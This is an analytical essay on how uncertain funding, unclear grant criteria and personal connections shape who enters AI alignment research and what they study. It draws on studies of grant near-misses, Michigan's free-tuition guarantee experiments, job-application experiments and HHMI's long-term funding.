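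Refusal probably has different effects too. The Dutch near misses could stay in academia without a Veni, so many of them gave up competing for grants without giving up research. Someone whose grant is their salary is more likely to give up both after a refusal. The NIH applicants who persisted had years of training and were applying to run their own labs, with grants that averaged $1.3 million over five years. A newcomer who has just finished a three-month fellowship has less experience and probably less time to try again.

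Studies of near misses are most relevant to the few applicants who almost won a grant. Most people whom alignment funders refuse don't come that close. When a funder accepts 6% of applications, the typical refused applicant may be far below the cutoff, and some should probably do something else. These studies can't show how many refused applicants a funder should encourage.

The American survey has a different limitation, which is that its respondents were reacting to cancelled grants, visa rules and a political conflict with universities at once. Foreign researchers' plans to stay in the US changed more than Americans' did. If one private donor left alignment research, it would take away money without making visas harder to get, so the share of researchers who wanted to leave the country could be much smaller, even if the share who had to find other work was larger.

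These studies all cover people who had already joined a lab, started a doctorate or applied for a grant. Tham and colleagues suggest that stories of late funding may also discourage people who are still choosing a career, but people who never apply for that reason don't appear in payroll records or in a funder's list of narrowly rejected applicants.

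## Does uncertain funding keep out people without savings?

Uncertain funding probably keeps some people without savings out of research, but nobody has measured how many. Academics come disproportionately from educated, well-off families, though much of that gap opens before anyone applies for a research grant. Stronger evidence is that applications from poor students more than doubled when a university in Michigan promised them free tuition, which most of them could have had anyway.

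### Who becomes a researcher?

Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, surveyed professors at US universities in eight disciplines. Among the 7,204 who described their parents' education, 22.2% had a parent with a PhD, compared with fewer than 1% of American adults who had one around the time these professors were born. In computer science, the closest of the eight disciplines to alignment research, 26% of professors had a parent with a PhD. About 76% of the professors said their parents had owned their home, while owners occupied 62% of American homes in 1960. Only about 15% of the professors on the survey's list gave their parents' education, and those with educated parents may have been more willing to answer.

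Only 11.8% of PhD recipients have a parent with a PhD, so Morgan and colleagues suspect that many people from less educated families drop out between the doctorate and a professorship. Insecure postdoctoral jobs could be one cause. But most professors trained at elite universities, and if students there already have more educated parents, professors would too, even if nobody dropped out for lack of money.

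*The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2024) compared people with PhDs in the same field from the same university, using a US government survey that covered about 30,000 to 80,000 PhD holders in each round from 1993 to 2021. People whose parents had no four-year degree were 13% less likely to end up with tenure at a research-intensive university than classmates with a parent who had a graduate degree other than a PhD. Parental education partly reflects family income. In 1992, American households with children had an average income of $29,300 if the parents had no four-year degree and $66,200 if a parent had a graduate degree other than a PhD.

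However, the two groups were equally likely to leave academia. If insecure pay drove poorer scientists out after the doctorate, they should have left at a higher rate. The survey covers only people who finished a PhD, so it misses anyone who couldn't afford to start one or gave up partway.

Research output explained at most a third of the tenure gap, and Stansbury and Rodriguez found no sign that people from less educated families had chosen better-paid jobs over prestigious ones. They conclude that discrimination probably explains the rest, partly because outsiders find it harder to build professional networks. But they inferred this by ruling out other explanations, and their data didn't include family income. People from less educated families also received 11% fewer National Science Foundation grants than others with similar research records, seniority, institutions and past awards. They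 may have applied less often or been rejected more often.

Stansbury and Schultz (2023), in *The Economics Profession's Socioeconomic Diversity Problem*, found that people with economics PhDs were more likely than other PhD recipients to have highly educated parents, and that the gap had grown over five decades, especially in the last two. Economists usually have well-paid jobs to fall back on, which suggests that insecure income is not the main barrier keeping poorer people out of research.

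The pattern is also older than modern research grants. In *Inequality in Science*, Airoldi and Moser (2024) traced most of the American-born men in a 1921 directory of 9,554 scientists to their childhood homes in the census. In 1880, 8.6% of the future scientists lived in households with live-in servants, compared with 0.4% of boys the same age. Scientists from better-off families also had 38% higher odds of being ranked among the leaders of their field than others of similar age with similar publications. These men grew up long before the US government funded science on a large scale, so uncertain grants can't have created the gap, though they may help to maintain it.

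A field that loses poorer entrants may lose unusual ideas. *How Socio-Economic Background Shapes Academia* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) quotes the summary of a large study of US academics covering seven decades. Academics from poorer backgrounds published as much as others on average, but they were more likely to publish nothing and also more likely to have outstanding records. They introduced more new scientific concepts and received less recognition. People who become academics despite a poorer background may be unusually original, so those who never got in would not necessarily have done as well.

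### The Michigan experiments

The University of Michigan gives free tuition to about 90% of its students from low-income families in the state, but they normally find out only after they are admitted. In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of promising it earlier. In 2015 and 2016 they identified 3,910 high-achieving students from families poor enough to qualify for subsidised school meals, and randomly chose about half of the students' high schools for the early promise.

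Students at the chosen schools received a brightly coloured packet with a letter from the university's president. It guaranteed them four years of free tuition, worth about $60,000, if they were admitted. The offer, which the researchers called the HAIL scholarship, required no financial forms and gave no advantage in admissions. Students at the other schools received the university's ordinary brochures.

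The guarantee raised the share of students who applied from 26% to 68%, and the share who enrolled from 12% to 27%. It cost the university very little beyond about $10 a packet. Enrolled students with the guarantee received an average of $23,907 in grants in their first year, compared with $24,566 for those without it.

However, the packet praised the students, told them about free tuition and removed paperwork, and any of these might have persuaded them to apply. Burland, Dynarski and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Certainty*, therefore ran a second experiment in 2019 with 1,796 students at 477 schools. One group received the HAIL guarantee, another received ordinary brochures, and a third received a packet much like the HAIL one. This third packet explained that tuition was free for families with incomes up to $65,000 and assets up to $50,000, but the university would check a family's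 finances only after offering the student a place, and students had to reapply for aid every year. The letters to the two packet groups differed in only one paragraph.

| What students received | Applied | Won a place | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brochures | 35% | 23% | 17% |
| Packet about aid that required proof of need | 44% | 26% | 18% |
| Packet guaranteeing free tuition | 63% | 33% | 26% |

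Telling students about the aid raised applications by 8 percentage points but had no detectable effect on enrolment. Guaranteeing the aid raised applications by 28 points and enrolment by 9. What Works Clearinghouse's *The power of certainty* (2025), a review for the US Education Department, gave its highest rating to the study's comparison of the information packet with ordinary brochures.

The information packet gave its criteria in dollars, which is more specific than what many alignment funders provide. If grant applicants behave like these students, publishing clear criteria would attract some extra applicants, but a firm commitment of funding would attract many more.

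The experiment can't show which part of the guarantee mattered most. The guarantee came before students applied, lasted four years and set the price at zero, and people may respond to the word "free" more than to certainty. Paperwork probably wasn't the main obstacle, since 98–99% of enrolled students in each group filled in the main financial aid form.

The guarantee also saved some families money. In the 2019 experiment, it covered tuition for every recipient who enrolled, while other grants covered full tuition for only 88% of enrolled students without it. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, over a third of Michigan families with incomes below $65,000 had assets above the limit because house prices had risen. Burland and colleagues doubt that extra money explains the results, because in the first experiment average grants were almost equal with and without the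 guarantee, yet the effect on enrolment was larger. But they could compare grants only among students who enrolled. Students whose families expected to pay because they owned a valuable house may have enrolled only with the guarantee, so the comparison could understate how much money it was worth to them.

The guarantee doesn't seem to have attracted people who weren't suited to the university. In the first experiment, the university accepted 46% of applicants with the guarantee, compared with 29% of all applicants. *Degrees of Mobility*, a follow-up by Burland, Delaney and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 61% of the students drawn to the university by the offer earned a degree from a highly selective college, and that only about 5% would have done so without it.

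Dynarski and colleagues first estimated that about a quarter of the extra students would otherwise not have gone to college at all, but the follow-up indicates that the offer changed where students enrolled, not whether they did. This makes the experiment more relevant to alignment research, because most potential entrants would otherwise pursue a different career.

### How far do students resemble researchers?

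All the students came from low-income families, so the experiments can't show whether certainty matters more to poor people than to rich ones. In the first experiment, the guarantee raised the application rate by 42 percentage points among students who had been poor throughout high school and by 40 among those who had been poor for only part of it. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

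The effect on adults could be larger or smaller than the effect on teenagers. Teenagers may be more easily swayed by a bright packet and have less experience judging financial offers, while adults can ask past grantees what to expect. The effect could still be larger for adults because they have more to lose. An engineer who resigns and doesn't get a grant has given up a salary, whereas a student who can't afford Michigan goes to another college.

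The odds of getting funded are a bigger difference. Michigan could afford its promise because nearly every student it covered would have received free tuition anyway. Alignment funders reject most applicants, so they can't promise everyone a grant. But Michigan promised four years of free tuition only to students it admitted, and it turned down more than half of the applicants who had the guarantee.

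A training programme could similarly promise applicants a year of funding, rather than twelve weeks, if they are accepted. This promise would cost more than the one in Michigan did. MATS, for example, accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension, so accepting all of them would mean paying for 25% more extensions. The programme would also be unable to refuse extensions to fellows whose work had gone badly.

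### Families, mortgages and visas

The same savings last some people much longer than others. Suppose two engineers each have $30,000. One rents a room and spends $2,000 a month, so the money lasts fifteen months. The other has two children and a mortgage, spends $6,000 a month, and runs out after five. A fellowship that provides housing helps the first engineer more, because they can give up their room, while the second still has to pay the mortgage. A partner's salary could reverse this, since a parent whose partner earns $80,000 may be safer than a single graduate with no debts.

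Interviewers spoke to 18 people who had entered AI safety or were trying to, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government. Thirteen said it was the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three said they could afford the move but knew others who couldn't.

Three of the 18 had won a career transition grant or a paid fellowship. One person who had made the switch still described transition grants as opaque and hard to navigate from outside. Seven had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable, though for some the problem was not knowing whether further effort was worthwhile, rather than money.

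These interviews are useful for identifying obstacles, but not for estimating how common they are. Most of the 18 interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on problems in AI safety hiring, so frustrated people were probably more likely to take part. Many wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications rather than research grants. Interviewees described people who never tried because they couldn't afford it, but none of those people were interviewed themselves.

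Slow hiring can exhaust savings just as a late grant can. One of the 18 went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. In a process that long, the engineer with the mortgage would have run out of money three months before the end unless they had kept their old job. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that when 300 to 500 people apply for each job, many capable candidates don't get one, and some eventually take work in other fields because they need an income.

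Losing experienced people could be especially harmful to alignment research. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others was limiting AI safety organisations. Someone who has managed software teams for 15 years isn't yet a senior alignment researcher, but may already know how to plan projects and supervise staff.

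Career transition grants can pay these people while they retrain, but only if they know the grants exist. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* makes this point about BlueDot's grants and argues that they work best alongside events or programmes that interest people in the field before they apply.

Savings may not help people whose right to live in a country depends on their employer. An engineer with $200,000 in the bank may still have to leave the country after resigning to live on a grant. If their children go to school there or their partner works there, the whole family bears the risk. Hiring tests that require several days in person can also exclude people who need a visa to travel or can't get time off work.

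Researchers who live outside the main centres of AI safety also have fewer options if they lose a grant. A researcher in Berkeley or London can look for a job at another safety organisation nearby, but one in a country with no such organisations must find remote work, move abroad or leave the field. Khvostov, a commenter on an online forum, noted that AI safety material often assumes familiarity with American and British careers, which makes it harder for skilled people elsewhere to see what opportunities exist.

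In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), freelancer Emily Marais wrote that she wanted more openings that didn't require moving away for months at a time. A paid fellowship abroad may suit a single graduate but be impossible for a parent caring for children, even if the stipend covers every bill.

### Can high pay or cheap living make up for the risk?

A large enough grant lets a researcher save for a gap in funding. Suppose someone receives $80,000 a year in grants, pays $20,000 in tax and lives on $30,000 in a cheap town. They save $30,000 each funded year, which is enough to live on for a year without funding. For them, a volatile income could be safer than a lower salary that left nothing to save.

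But these savings come only after the first grant. Someone with no savings still has to support themselves while applying, and someone who spends $60,000 a year on a family would save nothing from the same grant. High pay therefore helps people stay in the field more than it helps them enter it.

A grant can be too risky for people with little to fall back on, even where low salaries may make it look especially attractive. For an engineer who earns $20,000 and could live on $15,000 if the grant fell through, the earlier formula for a cautious person makes an $80,000 grant, four times their salary, worth pursuing at odds above 31%. If the engineer had only $5,000 to fall back on, the odds would need to be above 80%.

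Evidence from student aid also suggests that certainty can raise enrolment more than larger grants do. Burland and colleagues cite an experiment in Nebraska that doubled students' grants but didn't tell them whether they qualified until after they had applied to college. It raised enrolment at four-year colleges by 12%. In the 2019 Michigan experiment, the guarantee raised enrolment by 49%, although average grants were only about 5% higher. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Michigan figure is for one university, which can draw students from other four-year colleges, while the Nebraska figure covers all four-year colleges.

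Moving somewhere cheap has drawbacks. Researchers who live far from others in the field have fewer chances to meet colleagues and future employers, and those who move abroad may need a visa. A funder that bases grants on each applicant's budget may also pay less to someone who lives cheaply, leaving them no more able to save than a colleague in London.

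## Who applies when the criteria are unclear?

Unclear criteria can keep out people who would have won a grant and attract others who have almost no chance. In two of three experiments on job applications, stating the required standard led more of the qualified women to apply. In alignment research, people who know funders can ask them what the standard is, and funders find people they know easier to judge than strangers.

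### What an application costs

An application is worth making if

chance of winning × gain from winning > cost of applying

The gain from a grant is how much better off the applicant would be with it than without it. Applying mostly takes time. Suppose a grant would leave a researcher $25,000 better off, and the application takes 40 hours that the researcher values at $50 each. That time is worth $2,000 to the researcher, so applying is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 8%.

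Researchers can underestimate or overestimate their odds. One with a 19% chance who guesses 4% will not apply and will give up $2,750 on average, while one with a 4% chance who guesses 19% will apply and lose $1,000 on average. The one who applies at least gets an answer, which may correct the guess. Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021) point out in *When to Apply?*, a study of job applicants, that people who don't apply learn nothing about how high the bar was.

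Applicants lose little time to these mistakes when the form is short. At $50 an hour, BlueDot's fifteen-minute form costs about $12 to fill in, so an average rapid grant of $3,200 is worth applying for if the chance of winning is at least 0.4%. Academic proposals take far longer. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists who applied for US federal grants. The average proposal took its lead researcher 116 hours and the other investigators a combined 55 hours. In Austrian energy research, Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, found that a new proposal took about 50 working days, and that applicants together spent about 300 days for every proposal that won.

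Some of the time spent applying is useful. In surveys reported in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, 80% of applicants said developing an application had sharpened their thinking, and 85% said it had helped them find collaborators.

von Hippel and von Hippel advise researchers to avoid programmes that fund 20% of proposals or fewer, unless they have better odds than most or can write at least two proposals a year. Someone who submits one proposal a year with a 20% chance each time has a 51% chance of winning nothing in three years. They conclude that such rates will drive about half of applicants away from federally funded research.

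The 20% threshold depends on how long people can keep trying. Half would leave at a success rate of 29% if everyone gave up after two rejections, and at 13% if everyone gave up after five. The survey can't show when people actually stop, because it recruited researchers who were actively applying, though a few respondents said they had given up. Independent alignment researchers, who often have no salary to fall back on, can probably make fewer attempts than professors.

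### How competition uses up effort

Applicants decide how hard to work on a proposal as well as whether to submit one. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) modelled this choice in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. In their model, researchers' projects differ in scientific value, and those with better projects can write a strong proposal more easily. Stronger proposals take more time away from research. The funder sees only the proposals and funds the best ones.

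If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, everyone whose project is good enough to win writes a proposal of the same strength, and everyone else stays out. For the winner with the weakest project, the research time lost to writing the proposal is worth as much as the project itself. If winning took any less time, researchers with slightly weaker projects would also apply and raise the standard. Researchers with better projects need less time to meet the same standard.

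When fewer applicants can win, the standard rises for everyone. In Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative example, the researcher with the best project wastes effort worth 25% of the project's value if 45% of researchers win, 50% if 15% win and 69% if 5% win. These figures exclude the third of the effort that they assume researchers get back through clearer ideas.

Private rewards for winning a grant, such as promotion or prestige, increase the waste because applicants compete harder without improving the funded research. If the private reward is worth a quarter of the best project's value, the waste at a 15% success rate rises from 50% to 68%. The private reward may be large for an independent alignment researcher whose grant is also their salary.

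Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces wasted effort because the best applicants gain less from polishing their proposals. But applicants who don't realise how much depends on luck will polish too much. In von Hippel and von Hippel's survey, the time spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won, although weaker applicants may have needed longer.

Gross and Bergstrom used illustrative numbers rather than data. Their model also assumes that applicants have learned from experience how the competition works, so it fits a long-running government programme better than an alignment fund in its first year. The effect probably still has the same direction at MATS, where applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

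The model also suggests that a shorter form may not save much time. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its main application in 2014, researchers spent more time preparing proposals. If applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund behaved the same way, shortening its long form would save little time for those already competing for grants that average more than $500,000. It might still encourage people who now give up when they see the form.

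### Vague standards and qualified women

People who don't know the standard have to estimate both the standard and their own ability. Coffman and colleagues tested whether men and women make these estimates differently, and whether stating the standard changes who applies.

In 2017 the researchers invited 1,083 American freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork to apply for one of two short writing jobs. Both jobs would take about an hour, but the "expert" job paid $150 and the easier one $70. All of them had posted a score from a test of management or analytical skills. One group read only that the expert job required expertise shown by education, past work and test scores. A second group also read that most successful applicants would probably have a score above a stated number. A third group read an explicit invitation for people with that score to apply.

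When the advert was vague, 6% of the women who met the standard applied for the expert job, compared with about 22% of the men who met it. With the explicit invitation, 29% of qualified women applied, while the rate for qualified men hardly changed. After adjusting for differences between the freelancers, qualified women's application rate was about 10 percentage points higher with the second group's wording, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

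Only about 100 women in the experiment met the standard, roughly 33 in each group, so the rise from 6% to 29% is a difference of about eight women. Coffman and colleagues registered the experiment only after finishing it, so readers can't check whether they had planned this comparison.

They ran two larger experiments, the first on the online platform Mechanical Turk and the second on another, Prolific. In both, people took a test and then decided whether to apply for better-paid work. The second was an attempt to replicate the Upwork result, and Coffman and Collis registered its design in advance as *Whether to Apply: Fall 2021 Follow-up*. The World Economic Forum's *Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (2024) reports the results.

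| Experiment | Participants | Qualified women who applied | Qualified men who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork, 2017 | 1,083 | 6% with the vague advert, 29% with the invitation | About 20% with every advert |
| Mechanical Turk, 2018 | 1,502 | No significant change in willingness to apply | No significant change in willingness to apply |
| Prolific, 2021 | 2,243 | 42% with the vague advert, up to 62% with a clear one | 56% with the vague advert, more with a clear one |

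In the Mechanical Turk experiment, when no standard was stated, women put their chance of success at 39% on average and men put theirs at 48%. Most of the gap remained after accounting for people's actual scores and the scores they thought they had achieved, so women seem to have imagined a higher standard than men did. Stating the standard closed this gap among qualified people, but it didn't make qualified women significantly more willing to apply. Some participants disliked having their pay depend on someone else's decision, which may have mattered more to them than their odds.

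The successful replication makes the effect on women more credible but weakens the idea that vague standards deter only women. *Whether to Apply* (2023), the published version of the research, describes the effects on men as "mixed".

In a larger study, *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022) showed 10,468 people an invented job advert and asked how likely they were to apply. Men were willing to apply when they met 52.1% of the requirements and women when they met 55.7%. This difference is much smaller than in the popular claim that men apply when they meet 60% and women only when they meet 100%. The gap appeared only among less qualified people, whereas Coffman and colleagues found one among people who met the standard.

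Nicks and colleagues also tried to test clarity. One advert asked for "good leadership skills", and another for experience managing at least two people or leading others towards a goal. But participants didn't find the detailed advert any less ambiguous, so the experiment can't show whether clarity helps. A funder that rewrites its criteria should therefore check that applicants find the new version clearer.

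Information about the competition may also help. In an experiment on 2.3 million LinkedIn users, the economist Laura Gee found that showing the number of applicants for a job, whether high or low, increased applications, especially from women (*Telling job seekers how many other people have applied increases applications*, Tufts University, 2018). A grantmaker could easily publish the same figure, although applicants would also need to know how many grants it planned to make.

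Unclear rules can also affect how much people ask for. In *Do Women Avoid Salary Negotiations?*, Leibbrandt and List (2015) randomly assigned nearly 2,500 job seekers to adverts with different pay terms. When the advert didn't mention negotiation, men were more likely to ask for higher pay, and women were more likely to signal that they would work for less. When the advert stated that pay was negotiable, these differences disappeared. Men, unlike women, also preferred jobs where the rules for setting pay were unclear. Grant applicants often have to propose their own budgets, so a funder that doesn't say what salaries it considers reasonable may pay people differently for similar work.

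All these experiments involved jobs, and the clearest ones used a test score as the threshold. Research funders rarely have such a score, but they can still be specific. Coffman and colleagues cite tenure criteria at the University of Houston that ask for a book accepted by a reputable press and at least four articles or chapters. An alignment funder could similarly state the minimum experience or the kind of past project it expects. This works only if the funder applies that standard. A fund that makes grants when one manager is enthusiastic, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, would mislead applicants by publishing a checklist.

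Clear standards can also save unqualified people time. On Upwork, the explicit invitation lowered applications from unqualified people by about 7 percentage points. The total number of applications for the expert job didn't rise, even though more qualified women applied. Clear criteria may therefore be less likely than short forms to bring funders many weak applications.

### Trying again after a rejection

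The Dutch scientists who narrowly missed an early grant applied less often for the next one, but success rates alone don't show whether a rejected applicant should try again. Von Hippel and von Hippel looked at 50 survey respondents who had applied for federal grants in 2009–2011 and again in 2012. Of the 35 who had won funding in the earlier period, 17 won again in 2012, compared with one of the 15 who had won nothing.

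Because the second group is so small, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The gap between the groups could reflect better proposals, reviewers' respect for past winners, or both. A published average of 20% would be a poor guide for someone who had never won.

A rejection without reasons should usually change an applicant's estimate only a little. Suppose half of applicants have a 35% chance each time they apply and the other half have a 5% chance, and nobody knows which half they are in. Everyone should expect a 20% chance at first, 17% after one rejection, and 12% after three. That is still above the 8% break-even point in the earlier example, so they should apply a fourth time. Someone who stops after the first rejection because they take it as a judgment of their ability stops too soon.

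Encouraging researchers to reapply can waste years of their time if there isn't enough money to fund them. One researcher in the survey applied to the US National Science Foundation every year from 2004 to 2007. Each time the reviewers mostly blamed tight funds and suggested reapplying, and the researcher "finally just gave up". A more useful reply would have included the odds of funding for proposals with similar scores.

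### Applying through people you know

Data on American philanthropy are consistent with an advantage for people and institutions that funders already know. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) uses tax forms to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, between nonprofits involved in science and higher education from 2010 to 2019.

About 35% of grants went to recipients in the donor's own state, compared with the 5% expected if location made no difference. For research grants, the figure was 24%. Even large foundations with a stated mission to advance science gave an average of 30% of their money in their home state, in a sample of 27, many of which used open calls.

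A donor that supported an institution one year had a 69% chance of supporting it the next, rising to nearly 90% after seven years. Two donors that shared one recipient were far more likely than a random pair to share another. A first grant may therefore lead to others, as an early award did for the Dutch scientists.

Shekhtman and colleagues suggest that closer professional and social ties explain some of the local giving, but tax forms don't record these ties. Some donors deliberately support their own region, and distant institutions may never have asked for money. Donors may also renew grants because the work went well. The data cover grants to organisations, such as universities, where one department can lose funding while another gains it.

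The social ties are easier to see in AI safety. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a field in which funders and researchers work in the same few buildings, share homes and date one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people who used to work at Coefficient and Longview. These ties don't show that anyone has received an undeserved grant, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled conflicts of interest in good faith. But a newcomer in another country has fewer chances to learn informally which projects a funder wants.

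Contacts also save evaluators work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to consider someone he already knew than a stranger, whom he would first have to vet. The FTX Future Fund used contacts on a larger scale, letting regrantors choose most of its AI grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund chose evaluators who worked in the field they funded because, according to EA Funds, full-time grantmakers rarely come to understand it deeply. When the fund closed, a reader commented that many recipients of its remaining money would be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding it. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable as long as people recognised it.

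Funders have good reason to use personal knowledge of applicants. A former supervisor may know whether an applicant finishes projects, admits mistakes or treats colleagues badly, which proposals don't reliably show. Such knowledge can also count against applicants, as it did when the Long-Term Future Fund rejected people who looked good on paper.

But even an evaluator who judges acquaintances accurately and doesn't favour them can shut out good strangers. Suppose 100 people apply, half of whom would do excellent work. The evaluator knows 20 of them well enough to tell that ten would do excellent work and ten wouldn't. If the evaluator funds anyone with at least a 70% chance of doing excellent work, the ten excellent acquaintances get grants. The evaluator can only give each of the 80 strangers a 50% chance, so none of them get grants, although 40 would have done excellent work.

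In this example, better vetting would help strangers more than a promise of impartiality. If a paid work test cost $1,000 a person and reliably identified the excellent applicants, testing all 80 strangers would cost $80,000, or $2,000 for each excellent one, which is small compared with a $25,000 grant. Real tests are less reliable, but an evaluator could still learn much more from a cheap trial project than from a proposal.

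Funders could also hide applicants' identities. In an online experiment with simulated hiring for a coding task, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, found that people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job were more likely to apply when their résumés hid their gender and age. Without names, a funder's evaluators couldn't use what they knew about applicants, and in a field this small they might recognise the project anyway. A funder could hide names in the first round and check references in the second.

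An alignment funder can attract applicants from well outside these circles, as the Alignment Project did. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. The 60 funded projects included work in economics, mathematics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, won support to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

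The project combined an open call with published criteria, government backing and large grants, so its reach can't be credited to clear criteria alone. The figures for institutions and countries describe everyone who applied, not the winners. Of the three winning projects UK AISI highlighted in its announcement, two came from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, and the third came from a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI. Economists and physicists may be new to alignment, but those who are professors at universities like Stanford already have a salary, a reputation and colleagues who know how to write a grant proposal.

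## Which research agendas does uncertain funding favour?

Uncertain funding probably favours alignment research that yields results within months and fits a direction funders already know. The best evidence comes from biomedical science, where researchers with long, secure funding wrote more highly cited papers and moved to slightly newer topics than similar colleagues on ordinary grants. In alignment, the evidence is mostly statements from funders and applicants. Mentors and AI companies also push researchers towards many of the same topics.

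Funding could have this effect through selection, if theorists leave the field, or through adaptation, if they stay and propose experiments instead.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, gives biomedical researchers unusually long-term and flexible funding. In the mid-1990s, most of its appointments lasted five years. Researchers who lost their appointment at a review kept some funding for two more years while they looked for other money. HHMI funds "people, not projects", so its researchers can drop a failing idea without asking for approval. R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health were often shorter, paid for a specified project, and stopped if the renewal failed.

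*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. HHMI's first review was as lenient as its reputation suggested. About 16% of the scientists lost their appointments at that review, and their publications since joining didn't predict which ones. At the second review, 28% of the rest lost theirs, and publications mattered a great deal.

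HHMI had picked people who were already doing better than the average prize winner. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's influential papers, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of laboratory to estimate their chance of being appointed. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices, a method called propensity-score weighting. A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group and compared how much each group had changed since before the appointments, as the study of late R01s did.

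| Outcome | HHMI scientists compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Flops (papers that did worse than the scientist's least successful earlier paper) | 35% more |

The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged them after two years would have seen no benefit.

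Most of the rise in flops may come from researchers writing more papers rather than from bolder research. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't use the before-and-after method for flops, so they used simpler weighted comparisons. In these, flops rose by 31% to 37% and total output by about 25%, so the share of papers that flopped rose by less than a tenth. The share of papers that reached the top 1% rose by about 40%.

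The change in topics was also modest. Azoulay and colleagues dated each paper's keywords by their first appearance in the medical literature. The HHMI scientists' keywords became about 3% younger relative to the prize winners', or roughly seven months on an average age of 23 years. The HHMI scientists also reused about 10% fewer of their old keywords.

HHMI gave its researchers more money and more time, and per dollar they published no more than NIH grantees. Its long terms also came with freedom to change projects and detailed feedback from eminent scientists, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Universities nominated the candidates, which makes it unlikely that adventurous scientists put themselves forward, but HHMI's judges may have recognised people who were about to try something new. Adventurous students may also have chosen to join HHMI laboratories, so their choice of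 research could reflect selection rather than adaptation to the funding.

Everyone in the study was also a highly successful scientist with a university post. Patient funding seems to have let them use abilities they had already shown. A newcomer to alignment may need more guidance than they did, and could make poor use of five years of freedom.

### What it costs to change topic

Established scientists don't switch topics easily. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a topic and invites applications. Myers (2020) studied responses to these calls in *The Elasticity of Science* and found that scientists mostly applied when the topic was very close to their own. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile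 did. The amount of money on offer had much less effect on whether scientists applied.

An earlier version of the research estimated the cost of switching. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change in practice, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies initial funding of about $330,000 a year. The published summary omits the $1 million figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. It adds that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants may have been productive enough to more than repay the extra cost.

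If switching topics is this hard, funders will change what a field studies mainly by influencing what new researchers choose to work on. An engineer who has just finished an introductory course can choose interpretability or mathematical theory with little extra effort. After three years of building software tools and contacts for one of them, the same engineer would lose much more by switching. Funders' preferences in the year someone enters could therefore shape that person's work long after those preferences have changed. Switching is probably easier in alignment than in biology, though, because few alignment researchers have to replace laboratory equipment or breed new animals.

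Researchers can also change their proposals without changing their research. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the biologist Mario Capecchi to drop one of three projects, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammals. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed. A list of funded proposals may therefore make a field look more cautious than it is, but few people living on a single grant could risk losing it as Capecchi did.

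### Are reviewers too cautious?

*Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) asks whether governments support enough of the risky work behind breakthroughs such as mRNA vaccines. Since then, researchers have tested several funders for bias against unusual work. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews these tests and concludes that unusual work is consistently at a disadvantage.

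In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. After panel discussion, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same scores, a small penalty against an average success rate of 21%. A Swiss programme meant for unconventional research attracted more applications from scientists with novel track records, but was less likely to fund them.

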